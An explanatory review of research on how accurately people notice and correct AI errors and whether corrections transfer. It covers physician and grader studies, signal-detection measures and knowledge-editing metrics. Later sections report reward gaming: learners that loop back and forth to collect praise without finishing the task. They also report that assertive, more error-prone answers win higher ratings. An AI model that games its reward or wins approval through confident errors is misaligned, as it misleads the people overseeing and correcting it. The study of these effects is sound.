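# How accurate human corrections to AI systems are, and whether they generalize

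## What is a correction, and how is its success measured?

A correction, in the wide sense, is human input that responds to what an AI system did and aims to change what it does. Examples include clicking a thumbs-down button under a chatbot's answer, pushing a robot's arm into a better position, and writing that the second step of a calculation is wrong. The person who gives the correction is the teacher, and the system is the learner, which may be a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories), a robot or a language model. Whether the teacher saw the error, whether the correction was right, and whether its lesson carried over to other cases are separate questions, and success on one does not guarantee success on the others.

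In November 2025, AI researcher and OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy got access to Google's model Gemini 3 a day before its release and told it that the year was 2025. The model's training data ended in 2024, and its replies kept giving the year as 2024. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) reports that Karpathy then supplied news articles, images and screenshots of search results, but the model's replies described them as fabrications. He eventually noticed that he had left the model's search tool off. After he turned it on, the model retrieved the day's headlines, and its next replies gave the year as 2025.

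### Five steps

Karpathy knew exactly what was wrong. Suppose a less attentive user had met the same fault that week, asked which weekday Christmas falls on this year, and been told Wednesday. That was right for 2024, but in 2025 Christmas fell on a Thursday. Correcting this error takes five steps, any of which can fail.

1. The person notices the error. Wednesday is a plausible answer, and a user without a calendar at hand may simply plan around it.
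2. The person identifies what is wrong. The weekday is only a symptom of the wrong year. A user who concludes that the assistant cannot count days has noticed the error and misdiagnosed it.
3. The person expresses the correction. "No, Thursday" is true, but it leaves out the year.
4. The learner updates. Karpathy's correction failed here at first: he had named the fault and given evidence, and the replies stayed the same.
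5. The change appears in later cases. The coming New Year's Day was also a Thursday, and a learner still working from 2024 would put it on a Wednesday. If the correction fixed the year, the New Year's answer comes out right without further help. If it fixed only the weekday of Christmas, it does not.

The first step determines whether the person saw the error, the second and third determine whether the correction was right, and the last two determine whether the system learned from it. The "No, Thursday" example shows why it is useful to check each step. The user sees the right answer appear and has no reason to suspect that the cause of the error is still there.

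### Kinds of correction

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2025) surveys 141 papers on how people give feedback to learning systems. One of its running examples, a household robot that has to learn its new owners' preferences, can illustrate four broad kinds of correction.

In a *demonstration*, the teacher performs the task and the learner imitates it. For example, the owner puts a shirt on a hanger while the robot records the movements. A demonstration shows good behaviour but doesn't identify any particular mistake.

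*Evaluative feedback* is a judgement of what the learner did. For example, the owner might give the robot's cleaning 4 out of 10, or pick the better of two tidied shelves. The feedback indicates how good the behaviour was, but the learner has to infer what would have been better.

In an *override*, the teacher stops the learner or takes over, for instance by pushing the robot's arm away from a row of glasses. At minimum, this shows whether the person stepped in. When the person doesn't step in, the signal is ambiguous, because they may have approved of the action or missed an error. Metz and colleagues point out that a system can treat the absence of optional feedback as silent agreement. It would then record every error the person overlooked as approved.

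*Natural-language feedback* is a correction in ordinary words, such as "wooden surfaces like this one always need the special cleaner". Unlike a score out of ten, a sentence can state a rule and its limits. But software has to convert the sentence into a form the learner can use, and this can lose much of its content. One simple method in the survey is a sentiment classifier, which converts a comment into −1, 0 or +1. In this example, it would record that the owner was displeased but lose the rule about wood.

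Some researchers use "correction" more narrowly. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an improved version of something the learner has just done. If ξ is a stretch of behaviour and Δξ is the teacher's change to it, the change counts as a correction when ξ + Δξ ranks above ξ. A thumbs-down is feedback under that definition but not a correction, so figures for "corrections" from different papers may describe quite different activities.

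A "non-expert" may lack expertise in the task, in machine learning, or in both. Pinhanez (2019), in *Machine Teaching by Domain Experts*, distinguishes the two kinds of expertise using the example of nutritionists who teach an assistant for patients with diabetes. They are experts on food but not on learning algorithms. A member of the public who rates a chatbot's medical advice may not be an expert in either medicine or machine learning.

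### Where a correction ends up

A correction lasts the shortest time when it exists only in the current conversation. A language model generates each reply from the text so far, so the correction affects later replies by being part of that text. It does not change the model's weights, the internal numbers that training sets. If Karpathy had opened a new conversation with the search tool off, the model would probably have given the year as 2024 again.

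A correction can stop working before the conversation ends. For *RecalibrateGPT* (2026), a prototype chat interface, researchers asked 12 heavy chatbot users which corrections they retyped most and collected 96 examples. One participant kept retyping the same constraints "because the answer drifted". The researchers sought daily users through their own networks, so the study doesn't show how common this problem is among ordinary users.

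Software can also save the correction as a note and add it to later prompts. The academic search tool in *Generative AI Steering and Human Authoring* (2026) stores each passage a user rewrites and inserts it into every later prompt for the same workspace, with an instruction to use the new wording verbatim. An earlier design, which the survey *The AI Hippocampus* (2026) credits to Madaan and colleagues in 2022, keeps a growing list of requests the model misunderstood, along with the users' clarifications, and draws on this list for new queries.

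Such a system needs to judge which new cases a note applies to. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) gives a small example from database queries. A model that should find people aged at least 18 writes "age > 18" and so leaves out the 18-year-olds. The fix is "age >= 18". Saved as a note, the fix should help with the next "at least" query and stay out of a query for people strictly above 18. Applying it there would be overgeneralization: using a correction where the teacher did not mean it to apply. (In this system an automatic checker, and not a person, confirms that a fix works before the software saves it, but a person's note raises the same problem.)

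Notes saved by an AI system can stay wrong after the facts change or the user corrects them. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) tested two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, on a conversation in which a user called Alice became an administrator and then lost the role. Both products recorded the loss if it came up in the same session, but otherwise kept a confident note that Alice was an administrator. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tested assistants that save users' mistaken claims. Two turns of explicit instructions to edit the notes lowered the failure rate in later chats from 35.3% to 29.9% for one assistant and from 36.5% to 30.9% for another, but about three quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes. Retracting the claim in conversation did less. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) found that when compression leaves a wrong value in memory without the material needed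 to check it, the model keeps repeating the error, and that using a stronger model did not help.

A correction lasts longest when it is stored in the model's weights. *Fine-tuning* changes the weights by training an existing model further on new examples. The correction then applies in every conversation without the system having to retrieve a note, but fine-tuning can also alter answers that nobody meant to change.

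*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) is a form of fine-tuning based on people's judgements, usually choices between two outputs. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices by giving each output a score r. In the common version, the predicted chance that a person prefers output A to output B is e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)). Training then adjusts the learner's policy, the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation, towards outputs with high scores. One person's thumbs-down therefore affects the learner only indirectly, by slightly changing the scores of a reward model trained on many people's judgements, and it may have no effect at all.

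### From painted pixels to chatbots

Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen introduced the term "interactive machine learning" to research on human-computer interaction in *Interactive Machine Learning* (2003). Their program Crayons let people with no background in machine learning build an image classifier by painting. The user painted over some pixels of a hand and some of the background, immediately saw how the classifier divided the whole picture, and painted again where it was wrong. Research in this area focused mostly on improving the learners until *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) argued for studying the teachers. It stressed that users are "people, not oracles", described how teachers tired of a robot's constant questions, and collected evidence that people want to do more than label examples. In one case, people who could write whatever they liked on paper mock-ups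 of an email classifier gave about 500 pieces of feedback of many kinds. *Machine Teaching* (Simard, Amershi and colleagues, 2017) proposed a separate discipline to make teachers more productive, and drew attention to teachers who change their minds. Someone labeling web pages about gardening, for example, may first include botanical gardens and later exclude them, which makes the earlier labels wrong. Also in 2017, Christiano and colleagues published the work that Metz, Geiszl and colleagues call foundational for modern RLHF, and Ouyang and colleagues applied the approach to large language models in 2022. Choosing between two outputs has since become the standard way to correct a language model during training, although a choice conveys far less than the feedback people wrote on the paper mock-ups.

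### Measuring the teacher

Two rates describe how well a person detects errors. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the person marks as wrong. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the person marks as wrong. Both are needed, because a person who marks every output as wrong has a perfect hit rate.

The two rates come from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, which combines them into two further quantities. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well someone tells wrong outputs from right ones. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence of a fault they need before they object. The formulas are d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) and c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], where z is the function that converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve.

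Anna and Ben each check the same 100 answers, 20 of which are wrong. Anna flags 16 of the wrong answers and 8 of the 80 right ones, so her hit rate is 80% and her false-alarm rate is 10%. Ben flags 18 of the wrong answers and 16 of the right ones, for rates of 90% and 20%. Both have a d′ of about 2.1, which means they are equally good at telling right from wrong, but Ben objects more readily. Their equal skill doesn't show up in plain accuracy, since Anna judges 88 answers correctly and Ben 82. Someone who never objects would judge 80 correctly and catch no errors.

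In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a strong case of the same thing, but with language models instead of human reviewers. Five models audited restaurant recommendations, some of which came with a detailed account of the checks behind them. Hit rates stayed at 99% or above regardless of the account, but in the most susceptible model the false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 96% as the accounts grew longer. Chen and colleagues also counted "right-reason hits", rejections that name the actual fault, which made up 98% of all hits. This measure would suit human teachers well, because it separates noticing an error from identifying it. None of these figures measures whether the person's replacement for the error is right, so that needs to be counted separately.

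Some studies use these terms the opposite way. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) defines a hit as accepting correct advice from an AI and a false alarm as accepting incorrect advice, and it computes both rates only over cases where the person initially disagreed with the AI. A high false-alarm rate in that study means that people accept errors, rather than that they object to good answers, as in the usage above.

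### Measuring the learner

The clearest measures of what happens after a correction come from knowledge editing, which is research on changing single facts inside a trained model. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) traces three of them, reliability, generalizability and locality, to Mitchell and colleagues in 2022. *CaseEdit* (2025) lists a fourth, portability, as equally standard. They apply just as well to a correction in a note or a conversation. The table applies them to the case of a user who tells the assistant in November 2025 that the year is 2025 and that Christmas therefore falls on a Thursday.

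| What the test covers | Name in knowledge editing | A pass in the Christmas example |
|---|---|---|
| The corrected case | Reliability | The same question now gets the answer Thursday |
| Similar cases | Generalization, generality or generalizability | "What day is 25 December this year?" also gets Thursday |
| New kinds of case | Portability | The age of someone born in June 1990 comes out as 35 |
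| Unwanted change elsewhere | Locality (high when little changes) | Christmas 2023 still falls on a Monday |

Transfer is the effect of a correction beyond the case that prompted it, and it covers both similar and new cases. Portability is the more demanding test, since the learner has to produce an answer that appears nowhere in the correction. The locality test can be too easy. A learner that had started adding a day to every weekday would pass if the unrelated questions were about chemistry, but fail if asked which weekday Christmas 2023 fell on, so the informative test cases lie just outside the lesson's proper scope. *SCAN* (2026) also checks whether the edit has damaged the model's general reasoning and knowledge. An overall score can miss smaller losses because, as Simard and colleagues observe, a retrained model may err on examples that it used to get right while its average stays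 the same.

New kinds of case also involve *distribution shift*, a difference between the cases a learner was taught on and those it later meets. For example, Gemini 3 had trouble with the date because its training text ended in 2024 and its users were living in late 2025. Simard and colleagues list a change in the data first among the reasons working models eventually break. A correction that passed every test when the teacher gave it can fail later for the same reason.

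None of the four measures shows whether the correction was right. A learner that adopts whatever its teacher says will score perfectly on reliability, and if the teacher had wrongly said Wednesday, a high transfer score would mean that the mistake had spread.

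## How often do people notice that an AI is wrong?

People can only correct errors they notice. Researchers can measure how often people notice them by giving reviewers AI output with known errors and counting how many they find. Reviewers often miss more than half, even on tasks they could have done themselves, such as answering a patient's message or scoring a lesson.

### Experts reviewing drafts and scores

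In a simulation, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit and send. Four of the drafts contained errors. The summary in PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that physicians missed the errors in two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. According to Epocrates, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians did not adequately address the errors, and 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited. That is seven to nine physicians per draft, so several others must have edited the draft but left the error in. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error. Even so, 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

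The physicians were experts in the task, though not in machine learning. An error counted as caught only if the physician's edits corrected it, so a physician who noticed a problem but fixed it badly was counted as missing it. The true rate of noticing may therefore be somewhat higher than a third.

Some errors are much easier to catch. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one of 50 AI drafts described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed the description, all but the least experienced. This is a single error, but it contradicted what the physicians knew about the patient. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But it warns that omissions may be particularly hard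 to find, because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there.

None of these studies gives a false-alarm rate. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured both the false-alarm rate and the rate at which people detected errors. They tested EduPanel, an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten dimensions, such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on their own. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated their agreement with each score from 1 to 5, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points, and 26 of these planted errors passed the study's validity checks. The researchers warned participants that the assistant could be wrong but didn't mention planted errors.

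If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as an objection, the experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and to 10% of the AI scores that were about right. This gives a d′ of about 1.1, roughly half that of Anna and Ben in the earlier example. The criterion c is about 0.7, which means that the experts leaned towards letting a score pass. The hit rate rose with the size of the error, from 29% for scores that were two points off to 41% for three points, but it was still only 55% for four points, the largest error possible on the 1-to-5 scale.

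Dong and colleagues also report an AUC of 0.77, which means the experts gave a randomly chosen planted error a lower agreement rating than a randomly chosen correct score about 77% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. So the experts could tell planted errors from correct scores to some extent, but far from reliably.

The reviewers had two advantages in this test. They had already scored every video themselves, and the researchers kept only planted errors that a reviewer could verify from the video alone. One unplanned error did require outside knowledge. A biology video placed DNA replication in the first phase of meiosis, although it happens before meiosis begins. All 12 experts accepted the explanation in the unaided round, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI flagged the mistake. The test was also difficult in one way, because teaching quality is partly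 a matter of opinion and the experts agreed only moderately with one another before they saw the AI's scores.

The experts changed their own ratings in only 21% of cases where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% of cases where it was right. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognize bad output without acting on it. But an expert who sees that the AI's score is wrong has good reason to leave their own rating alone. The result is more worrying for a system that learns from reviewers' revisions, because the revisions would hardly distinguish the planted errors from the correct scores. The experts' average agreement ratings do distinguish them clearly, at 2.73 for planted errors and 3.85 for correct scores.

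### Checking the work or redoing it

One reason people miss errors is that thorough checking can take as long as doing the task. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked 12 experienced graders in computer science and psychology to oversee an AI that had marked student tests. In each workshop, the graders had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or under 15 seconds each. Most of them started to re-mark every answer and compare their mark with the AI's, which they found inefficient and frustrating. One psychologist said, "You still had to read everything, you still had to assess everything".

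In workshops held by Faas and colleagues, graders reviewing an AI's marks suggested checking only some of the answers, such as unusual ones, those with zero or full marks, and those where a few points decided whether a student passed. This is quicker, but it leaves errors in the other answers uncorrected, and the choice of what to check can bias the corrections. One grader who concentrated on answers with full marks felt bad about taking points away from students, while another who looked for marks that were too low had a better experience. If many graders preferred the second approach, training the AI on their corrections would make it more lenient, even if each correction was right. Faas and colleagues did not count how many of the AI's marking errors the graders found, so the workshops help explain why people miss errors but don't measure how often they do.

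Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that doctors may spend more time editing out errors and unnecessary details in AI-drafted replies than they would spend writing the replies themselves. If so, a doctor who wants the drafts to save time has to read them less carefully.

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people review code more carefully when they think an AI wrote it. In the study, 32 software practitioners reviewed four short Python files while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Some passages were labeled as written by a language model, but humans had written all the code, so any difference in behavior came from the label. The reviewers looked at labeled passages for longer, up to 60% longer for more complex code. But their eyes moved across the code in jumps of similar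 length whether or not it was labeled, which the researchers interpret as no change in thoroughness.

The files contained planted faults, but Khojah and colleagues chose not to measure whether the reviewers found them. They cite earlier work by Chandrika and colleagues in which people who looked longer at buggy code also found more bugs, so the label may have helped reviewers find faults. Reviewers may be less attentive in everyday work. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites Ji and colleagues as reporting that developers skip critical review of AI-written code and rate it as more secure than human code, despite evidence to the contrary. This summary is second-hand and doesn't give the share of faults that developers catch.

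### What half an hour of reviewing does

Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback in Vision–Language Models*, studied how feedback changes over a session. Their participants had a median age of 20, worked for extra course credit and needed no special training. They watched short video clips and checked a written description of each, with 30 minutes for up to 100 clips. Half of the descriptions were correct, 25% contained one error, 15% contained two, and 10% were completely wrong. Each participant used one of four ways of responding:

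- answering yes or no to whether the description was accurate
- selecting the wrong words
- selecting the wrong words and typing replacements
- writing free text, which could include details missing from the description.

The researchers scored the responses by splitting each description into parts. "A person puts a pile of clothes on the floor" has four: the person, the action, the object and the place. Participants earned a point for every part they handled correctly, including correct parts they left alone. A participant who missed the only error in that sentence would score 75% if the task was to select words, but zero if it was to answer yes or no, so the score is a poor substitute for a hit rate. The main analysis also left out the correct descriptions, so it gives no false-alarm rate.

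The researchers excluded 13 of the 149 participants because their average scores were below 60%, and analyzed the remaining 136. This was meant to ensure reliable data, but it makes the result look better by removing the people who were worst at the task. A company that collects feedback from the public would also receive corrections from such people, unless it filtered them out.

Quality stayed fairly steady for the first three quarters of the session and dropped in the last. It dropped most for free text, which started with the highest scores but ended below both word selection and word correction. Participants also sped up. Those writing free text were slightly slower at first than those replacing single words, but were faster by the last quarter.

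Shahriari and colleagues attribute the decline to fatigue, boredom or loss of focus. The time limit may have contributed, since it gave people who had fallen behind a reason to rush. The scoring may also exaggerate the drop for free text. Participants could score above 100% by adding accurate details, so some of the decline could reflect shorter answers rather than more missed errors. Still, the session lasted only half an hour, and people who review AI output for a living work for much longer.

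A similar decline appears when people try to spot fake news. *Industrialized Deception* (2026) reports that sustained exposure reduced the detection of fakes by 10.2 percentage points, and that more suspicious people were no more accurate. Suspicion may therefore make readers more likely to call news fake without making them better at telling fake from real.

In a second experiment, Shahriari and colleagues used the feedback to fine-tune two models that process video and text, LLaVA-NeXT-Video and Video-LLaVA. They trained the models on 80 clips, used 10 for validation and tested on another 10. The models had to judge whether a description matched its clip. Without human feedback, both were right 40% of the time. With yes/no feedback they reached 80% and 65% respectively, with word selection 80% and 57%, with word correction 84% and 68%, and with free text 90% and 75%.

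These figures probably aren't evidence that the corrections transferred to new clips. The standard prompt gave the model a description and the user's feedback on it, then asked whether the description was accurate. In the yes/no version, the prompt said that the user had been asked whether the information was correct and had answered "no". The paper doesn't describe a different prompt for the test clips. If the test used the standard one, a model could get the right answer by repeating the user's verdict on the same clip. The experiment would then measure how well a model uses feedback on the clip it is judging, not how well it judges clips without feedback. With only 10 test clips, small differences between the four kinds of feedback also mean little.

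The researchers also used another language model to turn the shorter kinds of feedback into full sentences. For Video-LLaVA, this raised accuracy from 68% to 82% with word corrections but lowered it from 65% to 26% with yes/no answers. Word corrections gave the language model enough information to write a good sentence, but when it had only a "no", it often made up a plausible but incorrect explanation of what was wrong.

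### Confident answers hide errors

Many people rely on writing quality to judge whether an answer is true. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had experienced hallucinations, meaning false or invented statements from a language model. Of these, 58% named poor content quality as the main sign. Judging by quality works less well when a false answer is as polished as a true one. Participants also couldn't report errors they never noticed.

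In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested the effect of tone. They used hidden instructions to make language models answer either cautiously or assertively, then asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors. The crowdworkers had no special training in the subjects but were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The three researchers annotated a sample of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rate.

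| Instruction to the model | Answers crowdworkers marked as false | Answers researchers marked as false | Highest possible hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The last column is the first percentage divided by the second. It is roughly what the hit rate would be if every answer the crowdworkers marked was really false, so the actual rates were probably lower. Assertive answers contained the most errors, but the crowdworkers marked them least often. Cautious answers contained fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

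The exact numbers are uncertain because the researchers' own annotations are only an estimate of the truth. Hosking and colleagues also combined several crowdworkers' judgements of each answer, mostly by majority, so an error that only one person spotted could disappear. The models are from 2023, and their error rates are a poor guide to those of current systems. But the influence of tone is a finding about readers, and there is no obvious reason for it to have gone away. Assertive answers also tended to get higher overall ratings, which matters for models trained to win people's approval.

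The same study shows that people can notice a problem and mark the wrong fault. In an earlier part of the experiment, some answers belonged to a different request. The crowdworkers rightly marked these as irrelevant but also marked them as factually wrong more often, even though the instructions told them to judge the facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that a bad first impression of an answer affected how the crowdworkers judged the rest of it.

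### When errors are rare

The value of people's objections also depends on how often the AI is wrong. A hypothetical reviewer with a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5% checks 1,000 answers and corrects every one that seems wrong.

If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the reviewer catches 60 of the errors and objects to 45 of the 900 correct answers. Assuming the reviewer always knows how to fix a real error, 60 of the 105 corrections are right. If the AI improves until only 10 of 1,000 answers are wrong, a reviewer with the same skill catches 6 of the errors and objects to about 50 of the 990 correct answers, so only about one correction in nine is right.

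If p is the share of answers that are wrong, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of objections that are justified is hp / (hp + f(1 − p)). Mistaken objections outnumber justified ones when p is below f / (h + f). This threshold is about 7.7% with the invented rates, and would be about 18.5% with the 44% hit rate and 10% false-alarm rate measured in the EduPanel test.

Some AI systems have error rates above the lower of these thresholds. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of UK general practitioners, 44% of those who used AI to write their notes said they found errors in 10% to 30% of those notes. That range includes only the errors they noticed. For code, *Securing AI-Generated Code* cites one analysis in which 45% of AI-written samples failed security tests and another in which 12.1% of AI-written Python files contained a detectable weakness.

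Errors were common in these experiments, appearing in 4 of 18 drafts in the physician study and half of the descriptions in the video study, so the results don't show whether reviewers would keep the same hit and false-alarm rates if errors were rare. Reviewers who learn that an AI is nearly always right might object less often, making fewer mistaken corrections but also missing more errors. If their false-alarm rate stays the same while the AI improves, a growing share of their corrections will change answers that were already right. Critique tools, which point out possible errors to reviewers, can make this worse if they raise the false-alarm rate along with the hit rate.

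## When people correct an AI, do they correct it rightly?

A person who notices an error can still teach the learner the wrong thing, often by giving a reasonable response that doesn't suit that learner. For example, praise affects a learner that treats it as information differently from one that adds it to a running total.

### Praise as information and praise as a score

In reinforcement learning, a learner tries actions and adjusts its policy to collect as much reward as possible over time. Programmers sometimes let a person supply the reward, for instance by rating each action as good or bad. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) examined the assumption behind this practice, that rewards from people work like the rewards these algorithms were designed for.

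Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) tested the assumption directly in *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*. A parent who gives a child candy for using the toilet may mean it as an incentive or as a way of saying "that was right". The distinction doesn't matter for a single action, but it can matter a lot for a task with several steps.

Suppose a dog has to walk to a house along a path of two tiles, one far from the house and one near it. The owner gives the dog 1 point for each step towards the house, including the step through the door, and takes away half a point for each step back. The day ends when the dog goes in. A human observer would understand that stepping forward is right and stepping back is wrong.

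A reward-maximizing learner values an action by adding the reward it brings now to the discounted value of the best actions that can follow:

Q(s, a) = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here s is the learner's position, a is the action, r is the reward, and s′ and a′ are the next position and action. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight future rewards get.

With γ = 0.9, going into the house from the near tile is worth 1 point. If the learner steps back instead, it loses half a point, but stepping forward again earns a point, worth 0.9 after discounting, and then going in earns another, worth 0.81. The detour is worth −0.5 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.21, more than going straight in. The same comparison applies each time the learner returns to the near tile, so it keeps walking back and forth and never enters the house.

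This is a positive reward cycle, in which the learner returns to where it started with a net gain in reward. The owner could break it by taking away a full point for each step back, or by praising the dog only when it goes in.

The dog would need neither change if it treated praise as information. Ho and colleagues call such a learner "action-signaling". It considers every policy the teacher might have in mind and calculates how likely the feedback would be if that policy were the target:

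P(π\* | h) ∝ P(π\*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π\*) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π\*) × ...

Here π\* is a possible target policy, h is the history so far, and f₁ and f₂ are the teacher's reactions to each action. The teacher praises both forward steps and scolds the step back, which fits the policy of walking straight to the house, so this learner goes in.

### Which learner people teach

Ho and colleagues tested which kind of learner people's feedback suits by asking 39 online participants to train virtual dogs on a grid of nine tiles. The dogs had to walk up the left side and along the top to a house, staying off the four garden tiles. Each participant watched 24 different dogs make one move each and responded to each move on a scale from −1 (a mild electric shock) to +1 (treats), with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between.

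Of the 39 participants, 36 gave feedback that a reward-maximizing dog could exploit by walking in a loop. For loops that included punishments, the researchers checked this against the participant's own view of what a dog would tolerate. For example, 25 participants thought a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by two praises to no feedback. One six-step loop, which led through the garden and back to the start, earned an average of 1.2 points.

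Some of the feedback also communicated the task poorly. Fifteen participants broadly rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded dogs for stepping onto any path tile, even when the step led away from the house. Most of these 16 had mentioned the house when they described the task, so they hadn't simply misunderstood it. They may have planned to first teach the dogs to stay on the path. But a learner that took each reward to mean the step was correct would have learned that walking away from the house was correct.

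In three further experiments with 180 people each, the dogs, or in one version a virtual four-year-old, actually learned from the feedback. Participants taught the action-signaling learners the whole task. The reward-maximizing learners learned to stay on the path but usually didn't finish, because they collected praise along the way. Participants did not respond by praising partial progress less. In general, people were worse at training algorithms that were better at maximizing reward.

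A simulated teacher that punished steps backward or into the garden, and rewarded only the final step into the house, succeeded with every type of learner. The task was therefore teachable, and the problem was a mismatch between people's feedback and the algorithm.

The participants may have had good reason to expect a dog or a child to understand what they meant. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found that people also interpret punishment as a message, and expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicates something. Ho and colleagues didn't test how people teach a learner presented as an AI, but they note that even people who understand reinforcement learning often create positive reward cycles by mistake.

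RLHF usually scores a whole answer at once, so a chatbot has no separate steps to repeat for praise. The dog experiments are more relevant to robots and software agents that receive feedback during a task.

### Praise changes as the learner improves

These loops would yield more reward if people tended to reward more than they punish. In *Teachable robots*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2008) reported such a bias among people who trained a simulated robot. Ho and colleagues found none in their first experiment, where the average response was −0.03, almost neutral. Their participants judged every possible move once, including the wrong ones, which may have given them more to punish than a teacher would usually have.

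Praise also depends on how good the learner already is. In another experiment by Ho and colleagues, 41 participants trained a single dog for 13 simulated days. The researchers had programmed it to improve over the first four days and then perform perfectly for a week, whatever feedback it received. Praise for the same correct steps along the path fell by about 0.05 points a day but was still clearly positive on day 12. A learner that treated these ratings as the value of each step would value correct steps less each day.

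Two algorithms address these problems in different ways. TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, learns to predict how the person will rate each action and chooses the one with the highest predicted rating. It doesn't add up the praise that might come later, which amounts to setting γ to 0. In the two-tile example, going in is then worth 1 and stepping back is worth −0.5, so the learner goes in. Any γ below about 0.82 also avoids the loop there. But as Ho and colleagues point out, a short-sighted learner can't use what it has learned to plan ahead. If something blocked the path, for example, it couldn't tell from ratings of individual steps that the house was worth reaching by another route.

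COACH, which MacGlashan and colleagues introduced in 2017, is designed for feedback that depends on the learner's current policy. It treats feedback as a measure of how much better an action was than what the learner usually does in that situation, or A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the average value of the learner's usual behaviour. If a correct step is worth 1 and an incorrect one 0, a learner that gets it right half the time should receive 0.5 for a correct step. At 90% it should receive 0.1, and at 100% nothing, so falling praise is a sign of progress. Real teachers only partly match this model, since people in the 13-day experiment kept praising a dog that had been perfect for a week.

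People who teach in words change their feedback in a similar way. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) recruited 104 pairs of people online to play a game. One player steered a robot to collect coloured shapes without knowing their values. The other could see the values and sent chat messages after each of ten rounds.

Early on, teachers tended to describe the values, with messages like "The light-blue squares are high valued". As the learners improved, the teachers switched to verdicts like "Keep it up excellent". When learners scored poorly in round six, teachers shifted back towards descriptions. Software classified the messages, and across the game 63% of rounds contained a verdict, 34% a description and only 6% an instruction about what the learner should have done.

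This is sensible teaching, because a beginner needs facts and a competent player mostly needs to know whether to carry on. But it means an AI developer who collects feedback on a system that already works fairly well may get mostly verdicts. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) classes verdicts as advice whose meaning depends partly on the situation. For instance, "good job" doesn't show a player which of the five shapes they just collected were good.

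### When the best response looks wrong

Sometimes a learner needs feedback that seems wrong to a person. *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (Chuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested this with a virtual dog on a row of four tiles. The door to the dog's home was at the right-hand end, and the dog started on the tile beside the door. Participants had to teach the dog to go right from every tile.

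If the teacher does the obvious thing and praises the dog for going through the door, the dog keeps going through it and never visits the other three tiles, so it doesn't learn what to do there. The best teacher first gets the dog to walk all the way left, by punishing moves to the right, which are correct, or rewarding moves to the left, which are incorrect. The teacher uses as little reward and punishment as possible so that this training is easy to undo, and then teaches the dog to go right from each tile. This takes 11 steps on average.

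The dogs used Q-learning, a method that stores an estimated value for each action in each position and updates it after every step. Chuang and colleagues proved that an ideal teacher could train every learner in the family they studied equally fast. So if people did better with some of these learners, it was probably because those learners behaved more as people expected.

In data from about 750 participants, people taught fairly efficiently when the dog gave little weight to future rewards and changed its estimates a lot after each piece of feedback, though they still fell short of the best teaching. Showing participants how each possible response would change the dog's stored values helped only a little, so not knowing the dog's internal state was probably not the main obstacle.

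The comparison is slightly unfair to the participants. The researchers excluded 203 of the 2,247 dogs because those dogs learned in fewer steps than the best teaching needs, which suggested luck. But the 11-step benchmark is an average that includes lucky runs.

### Choosing examples

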